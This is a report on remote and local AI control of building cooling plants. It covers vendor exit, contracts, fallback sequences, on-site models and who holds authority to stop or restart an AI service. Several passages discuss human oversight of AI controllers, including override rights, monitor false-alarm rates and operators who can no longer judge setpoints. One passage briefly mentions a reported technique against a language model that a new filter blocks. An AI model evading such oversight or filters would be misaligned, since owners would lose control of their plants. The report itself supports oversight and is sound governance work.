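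None of these accounts mentions any effect on a building or plant. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which was probably too short a time to put it in control of one. Such an order also seems unlikely to apply to a service like BCOOLER, which uses small neural networks trained on one plant's data. The withdrawal does show that a service renting a large language model can lose access to it within an evening. That is enough time to switch a plant to its sequence of operations, but not to test a replacement model.

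The error message in Willison's log included an instruction to switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A vendor might program its software to switch automatically. Heartbeats and setpoints would then keep arriving, and the site would have no sign that a different model was choosing the setpoints. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to find every system that calls the affected models, check what it falls back to, and consider whether a substitute needs review before they switch. At a plant, a suitable review would be to run the substitute in shadow mode while the sequence controls the equipment.

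Fable 5 also came back with a new filter from Anthropic. It blocks the reported technique but also stops a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. A list of water temperatures is unlikely to trigger the filter, but an agent that also debugs control programs might. Its vendor should therefore repeat the acceptance tests when a model returns with changes like this, as it would for a new version.

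It is hard to predict when this could happen again. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Lawfare) that the government has not published its framework for advanced models, and that it is unclear which models the framework covers. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only.

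### What contracts promise

GivEnergy's licence terms show how little a customer may be entitled to. As GivEnergy Software quotes them, the company provides access to its software "at the sole discretion of GivEnergy", and buying the hardware gives no right to use it. The company must give 90 days' notice before it changes the price of the standard tier, but none before it introduces a paid tier. Customers got a month's notice, which the company described as its own choice. Some had found old brochures that advertised the software as free forever. GivEnergy Software replied that a free tier would exist for as long as the company did.

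These are consumer terms, and GivEnergy left commercial systems out of the change for now. The owner of a large plant can usually negotiate, and the definition of availability is a good place to start. A promise of 99.9 percent uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, but a server can be up and still send no usable setpoint. If the contract instead counts the five-minute cycles in which a fresh, valid setpoint reaches the site, 99.9 percent allows about nine missed cycles a month.

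When a service misses its availability target, cloud contracts often compensate the customer with a credit against future fees, which is worth nothing once the vendor has closed. Many also cap the vendor's liability, for instance at one year's fees. At BuildingIQ's average revenue, that cap would be about $4,000 per building, while a spoiled batch of medicine or an overheated data hall could cost far more. Even with a generous cap, a customer may recover little from an insolvent vendor. GivEnergy Ltd owed its unsecured creditors more than £17 million, and its remaining stock was worth £114,711, less than 1 percent of that.

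The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers, though it cannot keep a vendor in business. Under the Act as adopted in 2023, a contract can require at most two months' notice from the customer. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, during which it must keep the service running, and the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. A provider can withhold material protected as a trade secret, so a plant owner could expect to receive measurements and past setpoints but perhaps not the trained model. Some of the duties do not apply to services built mainly for a single customer.

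### Preparing to leave

Keeping a copy of the data is the cheapest precaution. At the Trane site, which has 176 measurements and twelve setpoints, a year of five-minute records comes to about 20 million numbers, or 160 megabytes. The site can store them as they arrive instead of requesting an export from a company that is closing. The record should include the setpoints the plant actually used and which controller was in charge. BCOOLER's developers found that records from rule-based control were poor training data, so a new vendor would learn most from periods when the old service ran the plant.

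The model is also small. BCOOLER's ten networks would take up about 40 megabytes if each had a million weights. But they are of little use without the program that searches for setpoints, the list of constraints, and the names and units of the sensors. An exported model also becomes less accurate over time, since nobody retrains it after a sensor is replaced or a chiller is cleaned.

In software escrow, an independent company holds a copy of the vendor's software and releases it to the customer after an agreed event, such as insolvency. For a cloud service, the deposit needs to contain the source code, the trained model, the settings, and instructions for rebuilding the system. If the service retrains every day, a deposit made at signing would soon be out of date. The best test is for someone outside the vendor to start the system from the deposit alone. The owner also needs people who can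 run it, so an owner with one plant and no programmers might do better to spend the money on improving the sequence.

Even several months' notice can be too little if it falls outside the cooling season. A vendor that gives three months' notice in December leaves before the first hot day, so the owner cannot test the local fallback sequence under a summer load while the service can still take back control. Asking for a notice period that includes a cooling season is safer, and testing the sequence every summer is safer still.

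The vendor's access has to end with the service. Staff should revoke its certificates, close its accounts on the BMS and change any passwords it knew. They should also disconnect the gateway, which may otherwise keep trying to reach the vendor's old internet address. If the vendor's domain name expires, a stranger can register it and obtain a valid certificate for it. A gateway that checks only for a valid certificate would then accept the stranger's setpoints.

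An owner can rehearse most of this while the vendor is still in business:

1. Block the service at the firewall and disable its accounts.
2. Clear its last commands, and check that the setpoints in use come from the sequence.
3. Run the plant this way for several days, including a hot one, and check that its clocks stay correct.
4. Reload one controller from the owner's own backups, without calling the vendor.
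5. Compare energy use and temperatures with similar days under the service.

Running the plant on the sequence at regular intervals between rehearsals also keeps staff used to it, reveals its faults while the service is still available, and gives the owner a continuing estimate of what the service saves. If the sequence uses 10 percent more energy, running it one day in ten raises the plant's total consumption by about 1 percent.

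## What has to remain on site

A site that loses its remote service can keep its plant under automatic control by returning to a rule-based sequence of operations or by running the model on a computer in the building. A site with a local model still needs the sequence, because the local model can also crash or choose bad setpoints. The sequence is therefore the minimum that has to remain on site. It is easy to neglect because its faults stay hidden while the service works.

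### How a fallback decays

A sequence can become wrong without anyone editing it, because its numbers describe the plant as it was when an engineer entered them. The chilled-water sequences in ASHRAE (2021) need each chiller's capacity, minimum water flow and minimum lift. Lift is the temperature of the condenser water leaving the chiller minus the temperature of the chilled water it supplies. Most chillers need some lift to maintain the pressure difference between their two sides, so the sequence uses the minimum lift to limit how cold the towers may make the condenser water.

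If a chiller supplies water at 44°F and needs a lift of at least 15°F, the condenser water leaving it must stay at or above 59°F. A replacement chiller that needs 20°F of lift raises the minimum to 64°F. If nobody updates the control sequence, it will still allow 59°F on a cool day, and the new chiller may trip.

Technicians find other values by testing the plant. They set the speed of the condenser-water pumps by lowering it in steps of 2 percent until the flow through a chiller drops to its design value, and they repeat the test for each stage of chiller operation. A new pump, or scale in the pipes, makes the result wrong. A service that retrains on recent data can adapt to such changes, so the plant may run well for years while the stored values go out of date.

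A site can also lose the spare capacity it needs to run on the sequence. Suppose a building's load peaks at 900 tons. Two chillers can deliver 460 tons each with the colder condenser water that the service chooses, so the owner leaves a broken third chiller unrepaired. The sequence uses warmer condenser water, which reduces their output to 440 tons each. The plant is then 20 tons short, or about 70 kW, and the 50 m³ tank from the earlier example would cover the gap for about five hours. There seems to be no published case of this. An owner can prevent it by checking, before retiring any equipment, that the sequence can carry the peak load without it.

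CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend written procedures, and training in checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the operator's own senses. Zhou's *The State of ASHRAE Guideline 36* reports interviews with operators in Minnesota who had so little training in their new control rules that they might accidentally switch off energy-saving features when troubleshooting. The owners of the two buildings in the study asked for simpler documents written for facility staff.

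### Alternating control as a rehearsal

The team designed the Trane trials to compare energy use fairly, but the design also prevented this kind of decay. Trane tuned the rules beforehand, and control alternated daily between the sequence and BCOOLER. Over three months, the sequence ran each plant for about 45 days and took over about as many times. An outdated value that affected everyday operation would probably have caused trouble within a day or two.

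Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover, which makes sense when comparing energy use. In a rehearsal, those two hours matter most because they show whether the sequence can take over the plant from whatever state the service left it in. A site that copies the design should study them separately, checking whether any limits were broken and how long the water temperature took to settle.

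A scheduled handover is easier than a real failure. If the site always hands over at midnight, the sequence always starts with a low load and has hours to settle before people arrive. Varying the time makes the test harder, and occasionally cutting the connection instead of using the switch also tests the timeout. Staff still need separate drills in running the plant by hand, because the sequence is automatic.

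The cost of rotation is the saving that the owner gives up while the sequence is in charge:

$$\text{extra energy} = f \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times P\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the year the plant runs on the sequence, $P$ is its average power under the service, and $s$ is the service's saving. At 300 kW and the university's 9 percent saving, the plant uses about 30 kW more on the sequence, or 720 kWh a day, which costs $72 at 10 cents per kWh.

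More frequent rehearsals find faults sooner. If the fallback develops $\lambda$ faults a year on average, and each rehearsal finds any fault and leads to an immediate repair, the fallback is broken without anyone knowing for about $\lambda T/2$ of the time, where $T$ is the time between rehearsals in years. The table assumes $\lambda = 0.5$, or one fault every two years.

| Schedule | Extra energy per year | Cost per year | Time with a hidden fault |
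|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate days | 131 MWh | $13,100 | About 0.1% |
| One day in ten | 26 MWh | $2,600 | About 0.7% |
| One day a month | 9 MWh | $900 | About 2% |
| One week each season | 20 MWh | $2,000 | About 6% |

Alternating every day gives up half the savings, which is reasonable in a trial but a large loss if done permanently. One day a month gives up much less and still reveals most faults early. A whole week each season gives up more than one day a month and leaves longer gaps, but it can reveal slow problems that a single day would miss. If the saving were 13 percent, as at the commercial complex, every loss in the table would be about 50 percent larger.

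A site can combine the two by rehearsing monthly and extending one summer rehearsal to a week. BCOOLER saved least on hot days, so a rehearsal in hot weather loses less in savings than an average one. It also tests the sequence when the plant has the least spare capacity.

### Guideline 36

An owner who needs a better fallback can start from ASHRAE's Guideline 36, a published set of standard sequences for heating and cooling equipment. The first edition, from 2018, covered only air systems, and ASHRAE's *Guideline 36-2021* (2021) added central chilled-water and hot-water plants. The 2024 edition includes 23 addenda, according to ASHRAE (2024), and ASHRAE (2026) approved another in February 2026. Because the sequences keep changing, a site that keeps its own copy needs to record which version its controllers run.

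*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes the usual, simpler method as starting and stopping chillers at preset load thresholds in response to recent demand. This often leaves them running far from their most efficient load.

Better rules can save a lot of energy without any machine learning. Zhou cites a field test in which Guideline 36 sequences saved 19 percent at one chilled-water plant. That is more than BCOOLER saved, but the figures are not comparable because BCOOLER was measured against rules that Trane had already tuned. Even so, an owner may be able to get part of a service's saving from rules that stay on site. Better rules also reduce the savings lost during rehearsals, because the local sequence performs closer to the service.

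A fallback copied from the guideline may not work. At a small library in Minnesota, the owner hired a controls contractor to install the sequences without involving a mechanical engineer. The contractor programmed most of them, but several modes never came into use. Individual rooms also had too little heating capacity, so operators kept the supply air as hot as 90°F in winter, which conflicted with the guideline's approach. Weather-adjusted electricity use rose by 2.8 percent. This is one building with an air system, but a chilled-water fallback could go wrong in the same way if nobody checks that the rules suit the equipment.

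ASHRAE (2024) includes functional tests that check whether a site has implemented the sequences. A committee formed in 2025 is writing a standard test for the program libraries that manufacturers supply. Under one compliance route in California's 2025 energy code, new and retrofitted non-residential buildings must use some of the sequences, and manufacturers must certify their own libraries. Such tests can find programming errors, but a library that passes them will still run a plant badly if a technician enters the wrong minimum lift.

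Guideline 36 also has gaps. ASHRAE's working group on data centres is still deciding which cooling systems to cover first, so the owner of a liquid-cooled hall may have to write part of the fallback from scratch.

### Running the model in the building

The hotel controller that Ali, Rehman and colleagues describe is the most detailed public design for a model that runs and learns on site. Each building has one gateway, a small industrial computer with eight processor cores, a graphics processor and 15 GB of memory. The gateway runs three models alongside other software. A forecaster predicts temperatures, a controller chooses the chilled-water valve positions, and a baseline model estimates how much energy the building would have used under its ordinary controls.

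The first two models work in a five-minute cycle:

1. A scheduling program collects readings from the BMS and adds the weather. No other program on the gateway communicates with the BMS.
2. The forecaster compares its last prediction with the new reading, adjusts itself slightly and predicts the next temperature for each unit.
3. The controller proposes a valve position for each unit, and fixed checks, including the rate limit described earlier, adjust it.
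4. The scheduling program sends the position to the BMS, but only for units with the status "live". In shadow mode, it only logs it.

At 02:00 each night, a separate program trains a copy of the controller's model on the day's records and older ones, making up to 10,000 small adjustments. A penalty keeps the copy close to the model in service, so one night's training cannot change the controller's behaviour much. The program then scores the copy on Sunday records that it kept out of training. If the copy passes, its file replaces the current one, and the controller loads the new file between two decisions. Staff can undo the change by copying the old file back.

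Learning runs separately from control, so if it fails, the plant keeps running with the previous day's model. The gateway also saves its records in every cycle, so a program that crashes can resume without losing or repeating any of them.

Rollback restores an earlier model but leaves corrupt training records in place, which matters more when the model learns on site. Suppose a faulty sensor corrupts Tuesday's records and Wednesday's model behaves badly. Copying Monday's file restores the old behaviour, but the next training run uses the same corrupt records and may produce the same fault. Staff should pause learning and remove the bad records before restarting it. The Sunday test may also miss faults that occur only on weekdays, such as those in a conference room that is empty at weekends.

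The measured computing load is small:

| Task | Time or memory |
|---|---|
| Forecast for one group of equipment | 50–75 milliseconds |
| Complete decision by the controller, with 95 units | 172–188 milliseconds |
| One night's training | About 45 minutes |
| Controller's memory during the day | 2.1 GB |
| Controller's peak memory during training | About 5 GB |

A complete decision takes less than a thousandth of the five-minute cycle. BCOOLER's search needs more computation but, by the earlier estimate, would also run on an ordinary desktop computer. Computing power is therefore a weak reason for keeping this kind of model in the cloud.

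### What the hotel trial has established

The controller has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units at one hotel, so the trial has no energy or comfort results. Even an estimate of the energy saving has to wait, because the energy meter needed repair.

There is even less evidence for learning on the device. Since September 2026, the 104 units have run an earlier, fixed version of the model that the team trained on a separate computer. The team tested nightly learning by replaying 60 days of records on the gateway, which took two and a half days. It has set criteria for a four-week test with live data but has not published results.

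The earlier version explains why the team wanted to learn from the building directly. It trained in a simulator that looked up similar moments in the hotel's records. In those records, hot rooms tend to have open valves, because the existing controls open a valve when a room is hot. The simulator could reproduce this pattern without capturing how the valve affects the room. For 26 of 45 units at a second hotel, opening a valve reduced energy use in the simulator, whereas it increases energy use in the real building. The new version trains on the recorded sequence of readings and commands instead. This avoids simulator errors, but the records still contain few examples of unusual commands, so the model may predict their effects badly.

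Shadow mode also revealed differences between the training records and the building. The fans in the room units were off in 23 percent of cycles, but the training records had them always on. When a unit's fan was off, the model tended to switch the valve between its extremes. The shadow trial was useful in this respect, because a site would want to find such problems before handing over control.

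The team plans to alternate days between the new controller and the existing one, as in the Trane trials. It uses a formula from ASHRAE's guideline on measuring savings to estimate how long the test must run:

$$\frac{\Delta E}{E} = \frac{1.26\, t\,\mathrm{CV}}{F}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n'}\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)\frac{1}{m}}$$

The left side is the uncertainty as a share of the saving. $F$ is the saving as a share of total energy, $\mathrm{CV}$ is the baseline model's typical error, and $t$ is about 1 for 68 percent confidence. The baseline uses $n$ days of data, which carry as much information as $n'$ independent days, and the test lasts $m$ days. With a baseline error of 8.6 percent and a year of baseline data, measuring a true saving of 10 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about four weeks. Measuring a saving of 5 percent to within 2.5 points takes about four months. A month-long pilot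 could therefore detect a large saving but could not measure a small one precisely.

### Remote, hybrid and local designs

In a hybrid design, the vendor trains the model remotely and the site runs it. The hotel's fixed model works this way. The table compares this arrangement with a fully remote service and a fully local one.

| Failure | Remote service | Hybrid | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|
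| Loss of link | Setpoints stop and the fallback takes over | The last model keeps running but gets no updates | Control and learning continue |
| Model fault | The vendor can correct every site at once, but a bad update can also reach them all | The site can test an update first and restore the old model | The fault stays in one building, but the vendor may not notice it |
| Vendor exit | Setpoints stop for good | The last model runs until the plant changes too much or a licence expires | Learning continues, without repairs or security fixes |
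| Compromise | An intruder at the vendor can send setpoints to every customer | An intruder at the vendor has to send a harmful model as an update | An intruder has to reach each gateway or the route for software updates |

Losing the link is a weak reason to move the model on site. If the 300 kW plant had spent the whole 14.5-hour AWS disruption on its sequence, it would have used about 435 kWh more, worth roughly $44. A link that is down 1 percent of the year would cost about $260 annually. A local computer also prevents handovers, and at a site with an unreliable connection, that may matter more than the energy.

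The case for a local model is stronger when the vendor closes or an intruder breaks in. A remote service stops when the vendor switches it off, while a hybrid model gives the owner time to improve the sequence or find another vendor. The amount of time depends on how soon the plant changes and on any licence check in the software.

Fully local learning is hard for a vendor to support. After a few weeks, 200 customers would have 200 different models, and engineers would need a site's own model and records to reproduce a fault there. In a hybrid design, the vendor can test one candidate model against recorded data from many plants before releasing it. The hybrid design seems the better compromise for most owners with one plant and no programmers, provided each update first runs in shadow mode on site. A fully local design suits sites that may not have an outside connection, or owners with the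 staff to maintain it.

Hybrid and local designs both still need the sequence on a separate controller, in case the gateway crashes or an attacker wipes it.

### Products that run on site

Several products in 2026 offer at least some of this. In October, Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition, a system of AI agents and building simulations. *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) describes it as self-contained. It connects to existing building systems and has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Pilot sites include a hotel in Dubai, a shopping centre in Singapore and Vanderbilt University in the United States. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, according to Honeywell's chief technology officer, people would run the system for now, so these pilots may at first provide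 little evidence about autonomous control.

Honeywell also sells ComfortPoint Insights, which analyses building data on the premises, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Honeywell unveils ComfortPoint insights for on-premise data control*. Its main attraction is that customers keep control of their data. An analysis product can help staff find faults but does not replace a service that writes setpoints.

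A product described as "self-contained" or "on-premises" may do its calculations on site and still need the internet for logins, licences or weather forecasts. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask vendors whether a product can run without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to require in the contract that operators can switch AI features off. An owner can check the vendor's answer by disconnecting the product from the internet for a week during acceptance tests.

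### Functions that need a local reaction

Some functions have to stay on site whichever design the owner chooses. ASHRAE's sequences already separate local from networked control within a large building or campus. The pumps have to maintain enough pressure at the far end of the pipes, but the sensor there often communicates over the network. The sequence uses that sensor only to adjust a setpoint. The pumps follow a second sensor in the plant room, wired directly to the plant controller, so they can keep working if the network fails.

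Leaks in liquid-cooled data halls need a much faster reaction than a supervisory service gives. If a rack's coolant loop holds 100 litres and loses 0.1 litres a second, 30 litres will have escaped by the end of a five-minute cycle, next to equipment carrying high currents. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes recommended responses for its liquid-cooled racks, which depend on where the leak is:

| Location of the leak | Response on site |
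|---|---|
| One tray of computing equipment | The tray's own controller starts a shutdown timer |
| One rack, detected by the BMS | The BMS cuts the rack's power and closes its supply and return valves |
| One rack, detected by the computer-cluster manager | The cluster manager cuts the power-shelf output, then the BMS opens the circuit breakers and closes the valves |
| A row of racks | The BMS cuts power to the whole row and stops its coolant unit |

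In each case where the BMS acts, NVIDIA lists cutting the power before shutting off the coolant. If the valves closed first, the chips would keep producing heat with nothing to carry it away. The BMS and the cluster manager exchange heartbeats every five seconds through a message server at the site. This exchange doesn't need a cloud connection, although a cloud service could receive a copy of the alarm.

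NVIDIA (2026) describes policies that choose a response according to the leak's location and the number of devices affected, from a single device to a whole building. Wider responses stop more computers, so a false alarm can be very disruptive. Owners can adjust the policies in advance, when there is time to weigh that disruption against the damage from a real leak. NVIDIA recommends an on-site inspection when a sensor is faulty.

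The local message server needs the same care as BACnet's stored commands. NVIDIA requires it to keep the latest copy of every setpoint, so a controller that reconnects after a fault immediately receives a value that may be hours old. The controller should check each message's timestamp before using the value.

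## Who holds operational authority over the plant

A site can keep all of these functions in the building and still not make clear who may use them. If a chiller trips at night while the remote service is in control, the operator has to know whether to switch the service off, call the vendor or wait. That depends on who holds operational authority, the recognised power to decide how the plant runs. Several parties usually share that power, so it helps to ask six separate questions about it.

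| Question | Trane trials | Google's data centres, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | Facility managers, Trane and the developers together | Data-centre operators |
| Who can write a command? | The sequence by default, and BCOOLER once Trane has switched it on | The AI, subject to local checks and to operators' overrides |
| Who can stop the service? | Trane, the developers or an automatic trigger | Operators at any time, or an automatic failover |
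| Who can restart it? | Trane | Not published |
| Who may change the model? | The developers, who retrained it daily | Not published |
| Who answers for harm? | Not published | Google, in all three roles |

### How the Trane trials divided authority

BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant did not act on them until the BMS operator switched BCOOLER on. Because this switch was on the building's side, a mistake by the developers could not give BCOOLER control of the plant.

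The facility managers helped write the limits, but Luo and colleagues name only their own team and Trane as able to disable BCOOLER by hand. A manager who disliked a setpoint presumably had to call one of them. That may be good enough in a closely watched three-month trial, but an owner who buys a commercial service should have staff on site who can disable it themselves.

Control over the model was even more one-sided, because the developers alone decided which daily version to deploy. Luo and colleagues describe no step at which Trane or a facility manager approved one. There could have been about 90 versions over three months, so by switching the system on, Trane was accepting models that did not yet exist.

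It is more practical to let the developers retrain the model freely, as long as each version passes agreed tests, than to ask a facility manager to approve each one, since nobody can judge a neural network by looking at its weights. Larger changes, such as giving the service another setpoint to control or relaxing a limit, should require the owner's consent. The site should also record which version is running, so that staff can connect a change in the plant's behaviour to a change in the model.

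### Why stopping is easier than starting

Either company could stop BCOOLER if it was uncomfortable with the recommendations, without having to show that anything was wrong. After such a stop, only Trane could resume AI control.

This asymmetry makes sense because a needless stop costs much less than a missed fault. Suppose an operator thinks there is a probability $p$ that the service is about to cause a failure costing $L$, and that stopping it would prevent the failure at a cost of $c$. Stopping is worthwhile if

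$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

At the 300 kW plant in the earlier example, a day on the sequence of operations costs about $72 in extra electricity. A failure can cost far more. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 71 percent of 77 data-centre operators who had suffered a significant outage in the past three years said their worst one had cost $100,000 or more. With $L$ at $100,000, stopping for a day is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above about 1 in 1,400. If the worst outcome is a warm lecture hall and $5,000 in complaints and repairs, the threshold is about 1 in 70. Either threshold is low enough that a mild suspicion justifies stopping.

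Giving several people the right to stop the service also makes it more likely that someone will do so in time. If two people each have a 60 percent chance of noticing a fault, independently, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one will notice it. If both had to agree before stopping the service, both would have to notice the fault, and the chance of that is 36 percent.

Restarting requires more knowledge than stopping, because somebody has to establish what went wrong, whether the plant is ready and whether anyone is working on it. A developer in another city can't see that a technician has taken a pump apart. Maintenance crews handle the same danger with padlocks. Each worker locks the isolating switch, and the machine cannot start until every worker has removed their own lock. Giving only the plant's side the right to restart works similarly, because it prevents one company from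 undoing a stop that the other made for a good reason.

The calculation assumes that the fallback works and the handover does no damage, so the stop switch should start an orderly handover unless staff suspect an intruder.

A service that is easy to stop can also end up staying off permanently. An operator who would be blamed for a failure has little reason to switch it back on, while a vendor paid from the savings has a strong incentive to push for a restart. A deadline helps. For example, a rule could give the person with restart authority two working days to either restart the service or record a reason for leaving it off.

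### One company in every role

Operators of Google's 2018 system formally had strong authority over it, including the power to override it and define its limits. Gamble and Gao write that the operators were always in control and could leave AI control at any time.

Google owned and ran the data centres, and built the controller with its sister company DeepMind. If an operator and a developer disagreed about a limit, they could take it to managers in the same corporate group. If the cooling had failed, that group would have borne most of the loss. An outside vendor and a building owner, by contrast, have separate finances and lawyers, and often differ on how much risk a saving is worth.

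Gamble and Gao planned to widen the system's narrow operating range as the technology matured. Within Google, this was an engineering decision. When the vendor and the owner are separate companies, a wider range gives the vendor more power over the owner's equipment, so the owner should agree to it in writing. The Google case is good evidence that the technical arrangement can work, but it offers little evidence of how two companies would share authority.

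### The December 2025 guidance

The fullest official advice on these questions is the guidance CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Its definition of operational technology includes building management systems, so it can apply to cooling in a hospital or large data centre.

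The agencies organise their advice under four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, establish governance, and build in oversight and failsafe practices. They ask owners to first consider whether an established technology would meet the need. For a cooling plant, that could mean trying better fixed rules before buying a learned controller. The table lists several recommendations that directly concern authority and adds a chiller plant example for each.

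| Recommendation | Example at a chiller plant |
|---|---|
| Provide a failsafe return to traditional automation or manual control | The sequence takes over, or staff enter the setpoints |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | Remote control ends if the water stays above its limit for ten minutes |
| Give the operator control over disabling AI features | The switch is in the BMS as well as on the vendor's website |
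| Limit active control without a human in the loop | A person approves any decision to stop a chiller |
| Define roles and responsibilities | The owner and the vendor write down an answer to each of the six questions |
| Have vendors disclose signs that the AI may act wrongly | The vendor warns every customer about a fault found at one site |
| Log AI decisions under a separate identity | The record shows whether the service, the sequence or a person wrote a setpoint |

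The advice to keep a human in the loop is the hardest to apply. If it means that a person must approve every action, a service with a five-minute cycle needs 288 approvals a day, and neither BCOOLER nor Google's automatic system would have complied. A summary from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) more narrowly recommends a human in the loop for critical decisions. CISA and its partners also suggest that where AI actively updates control logic, certain events, such as reaching a safety threshold or changing state, should trigger human intervention. A site could then let the service change the water temperature by a degree on its own, but require approval before it stops the last spare chiller.

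The BCOOLER team would have found other parts of the agencies' guidance difficult to follow in the Trane trials. The agencies recommend testing an AI system on separate test equipment, and refining models in simulation before deployment. The team had no accurate simulator, so its first realistic test of a new model had to be on the plant itself.

The agencies write: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety means preventing the equipment from harming people or property. This means the model cannot be blamed, but the sentence does not specify whether the responsible human works for the owner, the operator or the vendor. The agencies also judge that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment.

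Following the document is voluntary. It does not create or replace any legal duties, but an owner can make parts of it binding on a vendor by copying them into the contract.

### Is the operators' authority real?

One view is that operators keep their authority because they set the limits and can override the service. A manager who tells a contractor to keep the offices between 21 and 24°C has delegated some work but remains in charge. Google's experience gives this view some support. Operators there asked whether they could have the savings without carrying out the recommendations by hand, and they probably would not have asked if they felt they were losing control of their plant. However, this account comes from the system's developers.

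The opposing view is that operators hold this authority in name only if they cannot judge the setpoints, notice a fault in time or run the plant unaided. They also need a fallback to switch to when they override the setpoints.

The evidence on judging setpoints mostly supports the sceptics. Luo and colleagues observed that BCOOLER's choices often differed considerably from those of the sequence, and some choices made by Google's system surprised experienced operators. An operator who overrode every surprising setpoint would have lost much of the saving, but one who got used to surprises might also accept a faulty setpoint.

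Google's staff learned new practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment instead of less, while handling the earlier advisory system's recommendations themselves. A site that goes straight to automatic control loses that chance to learn, which is a good reason to run the system in advisory mode for the first few months, even if the vendor considers the model ready.

Setting the limits is also difficult. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but had great difficulty listing every constraint in advance. When people carry out the recommendations, they can use that judgement every time, but under automatic control only the written list protects the plant. One remedy is to run the service in shadow mode, show the managers its 50 strangest proposals and ask which they would refuse. Each refusal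 may point to a limit that nobody had written down.

Whether staff can notice a fault in time depends on the plant. CISA and its partners warn that problems with an AI system in direct control can escalate before operators notice them. In the earlier example, a 50 m³ tank covered a 10 percent cooling shortfall for three and a half hours, which is long enough for a person to respond to an alarm. The air in the data hall provided a buffer of only about two minutes, so a right to override is of little use there and only automatic protection on site is fast enough.

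Staff also have to believe the alarms. Suppose a monitor checks every five-minute cycle, catches 95 percent of real faults and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of normal cycles. If one cycle in 10,000 contains a real fault, the monitor will produce about 100 false alarms for each real fault, or roughly three a day. Operators would soon learn to dismiss them. CISA and its partners advise owners to compare false alarms with the number of real events, because a low error rate on its own can be misleading.

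BCOOLER's two trials had far more attention than an ordinary plant would get, especially one with a single engineer on shift. The paper on the trials has 36 authors, nine from Trane. Not all of them watched the plants, but the team's close monitoring uncovered faults that the automatic checks had missed.

Staff can lose the skill of running the plant by hand through lack of practice, and sites may struggle to hire people who have it. More than half of the respondents in the Uptime survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs. At many sites an override will therefore mean switching to the sequence of operations, because nobody can run the plant by hand for long. The operator's authority then depends on how well that sequence works, so rehearsing the fallback protects that authority as well as the plant.

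There seems to be no published count of how often operators override a cooling optimiser. On the available evidence, operators have real authority over whether the service runs, but much less over individual setpoints. In practice, much of the power over setpoints belongs to whoever writes the limits and configures the alarms.

An owner can test whether a site's staff are effectively supervising the service. A year without a manual stop could mean that the service is excellent or nobody is watching. With the owner's agreement, the vendor could send a harmless but odd setpoint, such as water 3°F colder than the load requires, without warning the shift. If nobody asks about it by the end of the day, the staff are probably not supervising the service effectively.

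### What operators would allow

The Uptime survey shows that many operators would rather not grant this power. Donnellan and colleagues asked respondents which operational decisions they would let an AI make, assuming it had been adequately trained on historical data. Respondents could choose more than one.

| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
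| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shift arrangements | 21% | 24% |
| Changing equipment configuration | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Fewer than a third of respondents would let an AI choose cooling setpoints, even within predefined ranges, though 52 percent named greater facility efficiency as a benefit of AI. Some of the difference may come from operators who want advice on efficiency but intend to apply it themselves.

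The changes since 2025 are small. With 630 respondents in the first year and 613 in the second, the standard error of the change in the setpoint figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{630}+\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{613}} \approx 0.027$$

The 4-percentage-point drop is thus about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The share who would allow no AI at all rose from 6 to 9 percent, or about two standard errors, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real change. Donnellan and colleagues think the caution is probably a reaction to repeated reports of AI errors in business. They expect the answers to change as operators try specialist tools.

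The survey did not specify the type of AI, so a respondent picturing a chatbot might have answered differently from one picturing a system like BCOOLER. It also measured what people say they would permit, not how operators behave once a service is running.

On average, more than 90 percent of the survey's respondents were very or mostly confident in the quality of their operational data, which operators need to judge a setpoint. If other sites have sensor faults like those the BCOOLER team found, some of this confidence is misplaced, and an operator who checks a setpoint against a faulty sensor may approve it because of a wrong reading.

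### Aligned's read-only system

A recent purchase by Aligned Data Centers closely matches these preferences. In October 2026, the company announced that it would use Phaidra's Prism software across its sites. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) describes Prism as a "read-only intelligence layer". Prism uses operating documents and data from the BMS and power-monitoring systems to look for early signs of trouble, help staff trace causes and answer questions in ordinary language.

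Phaidra sells automatic control as well as the read-only product, so choosing between them means choosing how much authority to give the system. Aligned's chief technology officer, Michael Welch, said that such systems amplify the teams' expertise rather than replace it. He did not say that Aligned had considered and rejected automatic control.

Most of the six questions are easy to answer for a read-only system. The software cannot send commands, so nobody needs the right to stop it in an emergency, and the staff can ignore its advice. If the connection fails, control of the plant does not transfer. However, any saving from better setpoints depends on a person acting on the advice, which Google's operators found too laborious.

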